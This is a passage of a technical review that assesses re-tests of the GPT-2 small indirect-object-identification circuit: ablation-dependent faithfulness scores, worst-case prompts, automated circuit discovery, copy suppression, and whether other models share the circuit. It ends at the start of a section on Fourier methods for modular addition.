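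The account also predicts that repeating both names will cause errors, since the model is supposed to rely on detecting the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead of Mary did not raise the error rate (0.4%). This test uses no ablation, so it avoids most of the problems below, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

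### The original scores

Over 100,000 sentences, the full model's average logit difference was 3.56. To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. These averages keep the grammar but remove the information about which name repeats. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, or 87% of it.

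A circuit can match the model and still leave out parts that the model uses, such as a second group of heads that could do the task alone. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, and compared the average logit differences $F$ that remained:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

If the circuit is complete, this incompleteness score should be small for every $K$. It was small when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class at once. But when they built up $K$ greedily to maximize the score, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. Most of the sets found this way mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

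They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, but it failed the easier completeness tests and did about as badly as the 26-head circuit on the greedy one. Faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the simpler circuit, even though they had good reason to think it was less complete.

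So the original paper already reported a partial failure. Wang and colleagues also left GPT-2 small's MLPs running when they tested the circuit. When they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the circuit's attention heads rely heavily on parts of the model that the circuit doesn't explain.

### Is GPT-2 small right 99.3% or 79.7% of the time?

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives the model's accuracy as 79.7% and describes this as within the range Wang and colleagues reported. But the two figures measure different things, and Wang and colleagues reported none comparable to the 79.7%.

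The 99.3% figure is the share of sentences in which the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name. A sentence counts as a success even if the most probable next word is "the", as long as "Mary" (the right name) is more probable than "John". The 2026 audit had the model generate text and required the first word to be the right name, so the same sentence would count as a failure. Such cases could be common, since the right name had an average probability of only 49% in the original data.

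Accuracy also depends on the prompts. The audit used 300 prompts with eight different objects, and most of the failures came when the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts but was right on 92.5% of the other 255. It probably often predicted "the" instead, because "gave the keys to the" is a natural phrase. With other random selections of prompts, accuracy ranged up to 85.7%, and the model still failed on at least 75% of the prompts with "the keys".

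Neither percentage measures whether the circuit is correct. A model whose top prediction is "the" may still rank Mary far above John, and the circuit is meant to explain only that ranking.

### Changing the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) challenge the 87% figure most directly, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They list six choices a researcher makes when testing a circuit by ablation. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all six choices the same way.

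| Choice | Main options | In the original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, neurons, features | Heads |
| What to replace | A part's whole output (node), one connection (edge), or a full path from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or a value from another prompt | Average |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit doesn't use | Only those it doesn't use |
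| Direction | Altered values into a normal run, or normal values into an altered run | Altered into normal |
| Which parts | The circuit, or everything else | Everything else |

Miller and colleagues then varied these choices while keeping the circuit the same. Replacing edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Using values from another prompt (resampling) instead of averages lowered it, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered it. Some scores were above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored Mary over John more strongly than the full model's did, and others were below 0%, meaning that the circuit's output favored John.

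Some of these tests are fairer than others. The original paper specifies the circuit by its connections and token positions, so Miller and colleagues argue that a test should respect both. But the test that does so gave a median score well over 100%. That is also unfaithful, because it suggests that the parts of the model outside the circuit normally reduce the preference for Mary.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. One could equally calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. Suppose there are only two prompts:

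| | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 80% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 3.25 | 3.15 | 97% or 190% |

Dividing the averages gives 3.15/3.25, or 97%, while averaging the two percentages gives 190%. Averaging the percentages gives every prompt equal weight, including those on which the full model barely prefers either name. If the model's logit difference on prompt 2 were 0.01, the circuit would "recover" 15,000% of it. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, and dividing by such small differences is a likely reason. Dividing the averages, as Wang and colleagues did, is therefore more sensible for a summary, but it also lets overshoots on some prompts cancel shortfalls on others.

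That cancellation is a problem for the IOI circuit. Even with the ablation method held constant, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so a few outliers can't explain the spread. Scores were consistently higher when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary ... John") than when it came second. They also rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the replacement averages, which has nothing to do with the circuit.

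It is hard to single out one correct ablation method, because different methods answer different questions. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what fraction of the characters so far are x's. One connection in it carries information about token positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling that connection changes nothing and it looks unnecessary. Setting it to zero destroys the information, which makes the connection look essential. Both results are right. Similarly, zero ablation of the IOI circuit tests whether it includes whatever makes GPT-2 small expect a name at all, while mean ablation does not test this. The 87% therefore depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit.

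### Looking for the worst prompts

The circuit can also match the model well on average but fail outright on some prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for such prompts in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They paired each of 1,000 normal prompts with each of 1,000 altered prompts, which made a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the normal prompt and filled in every connection outside it with values from the altered prompt. They then calculated the KL divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's, a measure that is zero when the two are identical.

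In one version, any altered prompt could go with any normal one. In the other, the prompts in each pair differed only in the names, as in earlier work. For comparison, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also tested a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small for "greater-than" sentences, such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next number should be above 17.

| Circuit and pairing | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
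|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| IOI, any pair | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Greater-than, matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greater-than, any pair | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The unmatched results are weaker evidence against the circuit than their very poor scores suggest. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that mixing is fair because the proposed algorithm never uses the place or the object. However, KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, and Wang and colleagues only tried to explain the choice between two names. In many of the worst unmatched cases, the circuit's top prediction was "them", which shows that the circuit is a poor model of GPT-2 small's next word in general.

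The matched failures are more damaging. In one, the prompt places Stephen and Jacob at a house and ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The full model's top prediction was "Stephen" and the circuit's was "Jacob". In all ten of the worst matched cases the paper lists, the circuit confidently predicted the repeated name, which is the mistake it is supposed to prevent. Such cases are rare, but the greater-than circuit shows that a circuit in the same model can avoid large failures.

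The authors suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active around romantic objects, because the circuit did especially badly on prompts with kisses and necklaces. This is still a guess, since the data set had only eight objects and basketballs are also among the worst cases.

### Is the circuit better than a random one?

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would get. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared six published circuits with an ideal and with random circuits. An ideal circuit would pass three strict tests:

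- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to get the higher score.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the scores of what remains say nothing about how well the full model does on the same prompts.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit matters more than an irrelevant one added at random.

The IOI circuit failed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small model passed the tests for independence and minimality. Two of the six circuits came from models compiled from known programs, and they behaved as an ideal circuit should.

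The equivalence result adds little, since a circuit that typically recovers 87% of the logit difference will usually score below the model. The failure of independence is more informative because it means that useful task information survives outside the circuit. This agrees with the original paper's greedy search, which used a completely different method. On minimality, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little effect on faithfulness. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that every head contributed at least 1% of the logit difference, since a head can matter even if some of its connections don't.

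The IOI circuit did much better when compared with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full model, which nearly always lack some connection that the task needs. The hand-found circuit therefore includes many of the most important connections, even if it omits others.

When Shi and colleagues ablated by replacing values with those from altered prompts, ablating the whole model reduced performance less than ablating only the IOI circuit. A larger drop in performance after ablation therefore doesn't always mean that more of the mechanism is gone.

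### Can an algorithm find it again?

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, so they may have seen what they expected to see. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the model's output, replacing the value of one connection at a time with the value from an altered prompt. If this changes the output probabilities by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

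In the IOI circuit that Conmy and colleagues present, ACDC kept nine heads from three classes, and all nine were in the original circuit. This is good evidence that those heads matter, but little evidence about the other 17. The result also depends on the settings, since ACDC did worse on IOI when it tried to preserve the logit difference instead of the full set of output probabilities. The prompts used for ACDC also give another score for the 26 heads in the hand-found circuit, which had a logit difference of 3.24, or 79% of the full model's 4.11.

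A subtler problem with counting this as a replication is that Conmy and colleagues used the hand-found circuit as the answer key for judging their algorithm, ACDC. If ACDC had picked different heads, they would probably have blamed ACDC. By Nosek and Errington's standard, a test that can only raise confidence in the original claim isn't a proper replication of it. The same goes for *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit whose developers call IOI the most-replicated task in circuit discovery. They ran six algorithms on IOI and compared the top heads with the original classes to check their own code.

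These studies are also not fully independent of each other. Besides Conmy's part in the original, Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of the ACDC paper, the worst-case study and the hypothesis tests. The worst-case study and the hypothesis tests took their set-up or data from the ACDC paper, so a mistake in how the ACDC team translated the hand-found circuit into connections could affect all three.

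The circuits found by other automated methods can vary considerably. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts. A connection's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. Edge attribution patching (EAP), a popular shortcut, estimates these effects from gradients instead of running a separate ablation for each connection. With EAP, the variation often exceeded the average.

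This is a small problem for estimating an average effect. If the effects have a standard deviation of half their mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 5%. Choosing a circuit is harder, because many connections lie near the cut-off and small errors can change which ones are included. Méloux and colleagues used a refined version, EAP-IG, to find circuits from repeated random resamples of the same data. Across three models and three tasks, two such circuits shared on average 56% of the connections that appeared in either. GPT-2 small gave more consistent circuits than the larger models did, but changing several settings at once still produced many different IOI circuits. A different circuit from one automated run would therefore be only weak evidence that Wang and colleagues chose the wrong heads.

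### Why would a head argue against the right answer?

The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10 (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11), were the strangest part of the original account. They attend to the name Mary and then lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that this makes the model less confident, which reduces its loss when it predicts the wrong name.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it does much the same thing everywhere. When earlier parts of the model predict another "love" after "All's fair in love and", head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In an IOI sentence, the name movers have already made Mary likely, so the head suppresses Mary. This makes the model less overconfident about copying in general, but slightly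 worsens its predictions on sentences where copying is right.

To test this, McDougall and colleagues ablated everything the head does except copy suppression. What remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. In their paper, which Conmy also co-wrote, they accept Wang and colleagues' observation but replace the label "negative name mover", because it describes what the head does on only one kind of sentence. Anyone who had studied only that kind would have misidentified the head's general function.

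### Do the backup heads really wait in reserve?

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They chose the eight heads that now contributed most and called them backups. They suggested that GPT-2 small had learned this redundancy from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

Copy suppression explains part of the compensation without any backup heads. When the name movers are removed, the model no longer strongly predicts Mary, so the two negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues calculated that this accounts for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which seemed to work by a different mechanism. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole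 explanation for the compensation.

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, questioned whether the backups wait for a failure at all. Instead of deleting the name movers' signal, they turned it down gradually. They took 300 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names exchanged, and moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 from their normal values towards their values on the partner prompt. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal model, 0 at the midpoint, where the heads no longer favour either name, and −1 when the signal is fully reversed. For each later head $r$, they measured its contribution $E_r$ to the logit difference and fitted a straight line:

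$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

If a head activates only when the name movers are disrupted, its contribution should stay flat at first and then rise as their signal weakens. A head with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ opposes the name movers in proportion to their signal even in the intact model, and ablating the name movers just removes that opposition.

Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads, and seven of them responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, so removing the name movers' signal ($\lambda$ from 1 to 0) raises its contribution by about 0.89. Five of the seven backup heads in the test also responded linearly, with slopes between −0.018 and −0.127, and the other two barely responded. The second negative head, 11.10, responded nonlinearly at first, but linearly once they held 10.7 fixed.

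This is fairly good evidence that some of the "backups" are always at work, but it doesn't rule out the idea that they are held in reserve. The extra doses used to check the lines all fell between doses already fitted, so they are better evidence that the response is smooth than that it is exactly straight. If the fit leaves out the normal model, two of the seven heads no longer pass. The experiment also changed two of the three name movers, so it doesn't exactly repeat the ablation that first revealed the backups.

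The same paper suggests that ablation scores may vary so much between prompts because the same ablation can be a mild intervention on one prompt and an extreme one on another. Replacing a head with its average gave an average dose of zero, as expected. But for head 9.6, the average was so far from the normal values on 40% of pairs that the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1. For head 9.9, this happened on only 8% of pairs.

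### Which parts of the claim survive?

In GPT-2 small, on sentences like these, some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and the name movers copy the one that remains. None of the re-tests gives a good reason to doubt this account of the main heads. However, most of the direct evidence still comes from the original team, because outsiders have spent more effort on the circuit's score than on what each head does. The observed effects of the negative and backup heads also stand, but these heads need better names.

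The 87% is reliable only as the result of one particular ablation, and it is comparable with another circuit's percentage only if both circuits were tested the same way. The circuit is incomplete whichever measure is used, though the measure affects how incomplete it looks. The original greedy search, the independence test and the worst-case prompts all indicate that other parts of the model affect which name it picks, so it is too strong to say that these 26 heads are how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects.

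## Do other language models identify indirect objects in the same way?

Two models can share an algorithm, the kinds of attention head that carry out each step (such as S-inhibition heads and name movers), or the exact circuit, with matching heads connected in matching ways. The algorithm detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the other name. Tests support the claim that GPT-2 medium and the Pythia models use the same algorithm and, with some exceptions, the same kinds of head. The exact circuit differs between models, and even between checkpoints of one model. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen, researchers have mostly located the important parts without checking what they do, so it is still unclear whether these models use the algorithm.

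### The circuit in GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the original analysis on GPT-2 medium, which has 384 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. None of the three worked on the original paper. They used 1,000 sentences, and the model preferred the right name in all of them. Like the original team, they used path patching and worked backwards from the logits.

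They report finding every component of the original account, including mover heads in the later layers and three inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13. (The paper calls the third inhibition head 13.13 in some places and 13.14 in others, which anyone rebuilding the circuit would have to sort out.)

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium differ mainly in their negative heads. In GPT-2 small, these heads lower the logit of the right name. In GPT-2 medium, head 19.1 attends to the second mention of the wrong name and lowers that name's logit. It affects the logit difference more than any other head. It also depends on a mostly different set of heads than the mover heads do, so the larger model seems to have a second way of using the repetition.

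### Pythia keeps the algorithm while the heads change

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuit in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many checkpoints across 300 billion tokens of training. They left out the 70-million-parameter model because it never learned the task.

They first worked out the circuit of the 160-million-parameter model at the end of training, then measured how much of each step came from heads of the expected kind. For the steering step, for example, they added up the effects of all earlier heads on the name movers and calculated the share from S-inhibition heads. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the final answer. These shares stayed fairly level during training and were also high in the larger models.

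Meanwhile, individual heads changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, so the model could still do the task. A circuit map made at 20 billion tokens would have had an outdated list of heads by 40 billion, but it would still have described the algorithm correctly.

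The evidence is stronger for the S-inhibition step than for the others. A head counted as an S-inhibition head only if removing its information about position lowered the logit difference and shifted the name movers' attention from the right name to the wrong one. The standard for name movers was much lower. A head needed to score only 10% on the original paper's copying test, whereas GPT-2 small's name movers had scored over 95%. Tigges and colleagues also required the head to affect the answer, but "name mover" is still a looser label here than in the original paper. For the detection step, a head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score.

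Two exceptions concern the kinds of head. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits, so it presumably relies on induction heads to detect the repetition. Pythia's copy-suppression heads also help with the task by lowering the wrong name's score, and Merullo and colleagues found the same in GPT-2 medium. In both cases, these heads work largely without the signal that steers the name movers. GPT-2 small, the first model studied, may be unusual in this respect.

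Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models tend to have larger circuits. They searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of each model's performance, and the average number of parts in these circuits correlated with model size at 0.72. They suggest that more heads share each role in a bigger model. There are only a few Pythia sizes in this range, though, so the correlation could be due to chance. The models also all come from one family with the same training data, so they may be more alike than models from different developers.

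### How many heads carry the answer?

Changing only the random seed is a cleaner test of whether training always leads to the same circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five public models of the same architecture, trained with the same recipe as each other and differing from each other only in seed. All six chose the right name 98.9–99.8% of the time.

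Their interchange test asks how few heads it takes to change the model's answer:

1. Take two prompts that differ only in which name repeats. In the base prompt the right answer is "Mary", and in the donor prompt it is "John".
2. Run the donor prompt and store what each attention head writes at the last token.
3. Run the base prompt, but replace the last-token outputs of a chosen set of heads $S$ with the stored ones. Let the rest of the model respond.
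4. Count a success if the model now prefers "John".

If $\mu_S$ is the success rate over many pairs of prompts, the number of heads needed at a threshold $\tau$ is

$$M_\tau = \min\{|S| : \mu_S > \tau\}.$$

He and colleagues picked the 14 most influential heads in each model and tried all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 prompt pairs. They also tried each of the 144 heads alone and in every possible pair, to check that no smaller set existed elsewhere. In the table, "8.6" means head 6 of layer 8.

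| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed at 0.9 | Which heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

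The test covers only the last token and finds just enough heads to flip the answer, which is three in GPT-2 small and two in each seed model. These counts are therefore consistent with the original circuit's 26 heads. The result also supports the original account, because all three heads found in GPT-2 small are among the four that Wang and colleagues had labelled S-inhibition heads.

The difference between three heads and two depends little on the threshold, even though several of the success rates are close to 90%. Any threshold from 0.48 to 0.90 gives the same counts. At 0.95, the seed models differ from each other, with three still needing two heads and the other two needing three. In one seed model, the count at 0.95 went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed.

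The difference between GPT-2 small and the other five may not come from the seed. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on its own data, while the seed models were trained on a public imitation of that data and use a slightly different attention calculation. The fair comparison is among the five seed models, which look rather similar. Each has exactly one pair of heads that passes at 0.9, with one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. GPT-2 small has its S-inhibition heads and name movers in roughly the same places. But the interchange test can't show what the heads in these pairs do, so their position only hints that the seed models use the same kinds of head.

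### Llama, Gemma and Qwen

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes IOI for four models. When the models had to generate the name, Qwen-2.5 0.5B got 99% right, GPT-2 small 92%, Gemma-2 2B 82% and Llama-3.1 8B 69%. Llama is the largest of the four, so it is probably not the worst at this task. A model fails this test whenever it continues with another plausible word, as was also true for the 79.7% figure for GPT-2 small.

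Mueller and colleagues then compared automated methods for finding circuits of many sizes. They score a method by how far its circuits' faithfulness $f$ is from 1, averaged over the proportion $k$ of the model's connections that each circuit keeps:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

On a scale where zero is perfect, one version of EAP-IG scored 0.03 on GPT-2 small and Qwen, 0.04 on Gemma and 0.00 on Llama, while random circuits scored 0.69–0.75. So in all four models, a limited part of the network can reproduce the preference for the right name. The score is weak evidence of how small that part can be, because a method could get 0.03 even if its circuits failed completely whenever they kept less than 3% of the connections. The score also doesn't measure which algorithm the models use. The benchmark tests that separately by checking whether particular activations represent the repeated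 name and its position, but Mueller and colleagues ran the IOI version of this test only on heads from the original GPT-2 small circuit.

He and colleagues applied their interchange test to seven newer models, all of which preferred the right name on at least 99% of prompts. These models have too many heads to test every subset, so He and colleagues used a search to find small candidate sets, then tested those on fresh prompts until the evidence was strong enough to limit the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%. To set lower bounds on the number of heads needed, they ruled out every head on its own and, in four of the models, every pair.

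| Model | Parameters (billions) | Attention heads | Heads needed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 0.36 | 480 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 336 | 3–4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 336 | 3–5 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 | 768 | 2–4 |
| Granite 3.1 | 2.5 | 1,280 | 2–4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3.1 | 576 | 3–6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 | 784 | 2–7 |

A handful of heads at the last token is enough to change the answer in every model, as in GPT-2 small. Something like S-inhibition heads in the newer models would explain this, but other algorithms could also pass the answer through a few heads. The ranges are too wide to show whether larger models need more heads. Testing for the same algorithm would require checking the roles of these heads, as Merullo and colleagues did for heads in GPT-2 medium.

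### Is the circuit specific to indirect objects?

Merullo and colleagues also found that GPT-2 medium uses much of its IOI circuit for a task that looks quite different. In their version of the Colored Objects task, a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then end with a question about the pencil's colour. The model always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. The two tasks' circuits contained 32 heads between them and shared 25 (78%). Many of the same mover heads copied the answer. The inhibition heads were also active, but they spread their attention over all three colours and so gave the movers no useful signal.

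Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative head gave 78.1%. The intervention is a good test of the proposed mechanism, but not a practical way to improve the model, since the researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The mover heads responded as the IOI account predicts, attending less to the wrong colours and contributing about three times as much to the right answer.

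In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) object to treating overlap such as the 78% as evidence of a shared algorithm, because two tasks may share parts that every task needs. They studied IOI and five other tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each prompt, an automated method selected the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of its prompts.

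These circuits were consistent across prompts. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit typically covered 89% of the parts selected for a single prompt. Ablating the IOI circuit also hurt IOI performance more than ablating random parts of the same types. But across the six tasks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a different selection method, RelP, the gap was 5.4 points. Ablating whole MLP blocks can damage a model so badly that it fails at everything, which would hide any difference between tasks. However, Li and Subramani reached the same conclusion with a gentler ablation that uses averages instead of zeros.

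Comparing IOI circuits across models by running an automated search on each has a serious problem. The circuits could look alike just because they contain general-purpose parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The search method can also affect the circuit more than the task does. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined parts, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

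The objection is weaker against Merullo and colleagues' own result. They checked the roles of the attention heads in both circuits, and their repair experiment tested what the heads do as well as which ones overlap. They also found that only three of the 18 parts of the same model's circuit for the greater-than task belonged to the IOI circuit, so their method does not automatically produce a high overlap.

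Li and Subramani also built circuits from individual MLP neurons. These were much more specific to their tasks, with gaps of 27–29 points, except on IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This would make sense if attention heads perform most of the computation specific to IOI, as in the original account. Alternatively, too few neurons may have recurred across prompts for their removal to affect accuracy.

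### Prompts that should defeat the algorithm

An account of GPT-2 small that holds only for one sentence pattern would be a poor guide to other models. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the same model on different prompts. Their "DoubleIO" prompts add a clause such as "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink, so both names appear twice. "TripleIO" prompts mention Mary a third time. An algorithm that simply discards repeated names should rule out both names on DoubleIO prompts, and one that discards the most repeated name should choose John on TripleIO prompts.

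The original paper had tried prompts like DoubleIO on the full model and found more errors. Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit as well, on 200 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The full model still favours Mary, but less and less strongly. (The paper reports that it picks Mary about 89% of the time on DoubleIO, but this figure appears to be the average logit difference converted into a probability, so it isn't comparable with the original paper's count of errors.) The circuit's performance hardly drops, even on prompts where its supposed algorithm should fail.

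Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way they tested the circuit. The original circuit includes connections into the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John", because no other name repeats on ordinary prompts. The test ablates everything else, including any signal that Mary repeats too. The isolated circuit can therefore detect only that John is repeated, which leads to the right answer every time. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John". The paper calls this "S2 hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject.

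The abstract says the circuit generalizes "surprisingly well", which is too generous to the original circuit. A circuit that gives 259% of the model's logit difference describes the model badly, however often it gets the right name. The new circuits that Nainani and colleagues found for the altered prompts are better evidence. They contained all the original heads and added only connections from the extra tokens, with 92% of connections overlapping for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. GPT-2 small apparently uses the same heads on all three kinds of prompt.

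The description of the algorithm needs correcting, because "discard the repeated name" predicts GPT-2 small's behaviour only when one name repeats. When both names repeat, the model must use some further information to prefer Mary. The tests on GPT-2 medium and Pythia used the original kind of prompt, so they show that those models share the simple version of the algorithm. Testing them on DoubleIO prompts, where both names repeat, would be an easy way to find out whether they also share whatever GPT-2 small does when that version fails.

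## Do independently trained networks learn the same Fourier method for modular addition?

Networks that can do modular addition, such as 10 + 3 = 1 on a clock face, are tiny, so researchers checking a published account of one usually train their own instead of downloading the original. Most outside work consists of reimplementations and transfer tests.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on sums modulo 113 and concluded that it turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. Other teams checking this account nearly always find the sines and cosines it requires, but they disagree about how networks combine them.

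### Learning long after memorising

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported grokking, in which a small transformer memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts getting unseen cases right.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied takes the input "a b =", where a and b each run from 0 to 112, giving 12,769 possible pairs. It trained on 30% of them. Its accuracy on those pairs soon reached 100%, while its accuracy on the rest stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs. Memorised sums don't help with new pairs, so by then the network must have learned some general method.

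### Adding by rotation

Choose a whole number $k$, called the frequency, and let $w = 2\pi k/p$, where $p$ is the modulus. The method places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$. Wrapping around needs no extra work, because adding $p$ to a number turns it through $k$ full circles and brings it back to the same point. The network then proceeds as follows:

1. The embedding, which looks up a vector for each input, supplies $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$.
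2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

4. The network adds these scores over several frequencies:

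$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

Only step 2 multiplies quantities that depend on the input. In step 3, $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are fixed numbers for each answer, so a weighted sum is enough. If $p$ is prime, each cosine in step 4 reaches its maximum of 1 only when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, which makes $c$ the right answer. (A real network also gives each frequency its own weight.)

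Take $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2.

| Frequencies used | Score of 2 | Scores of 1 and 3 | Scores of 0 and 4 | Scores of 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The right answer scores only 0.38 above its neighbours with one frequency, 1.60 with two, and 3.50 with three. Using more than three doesn't help here, since frequencies 4, 5 and 6 repeat the same cosines.

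A single frequency is much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when the modulus is large. With $p = 113$, the right answer scores 1, but some wrong answer always scores $\cos(2\pi/113)$, or 0.998, whichever frequency the network uses. At frequency 14, that wrong answer is 8 away from the right one. It scores −0.99 at frequency 35, so the two frequencies together rule it out.

### The original evidence

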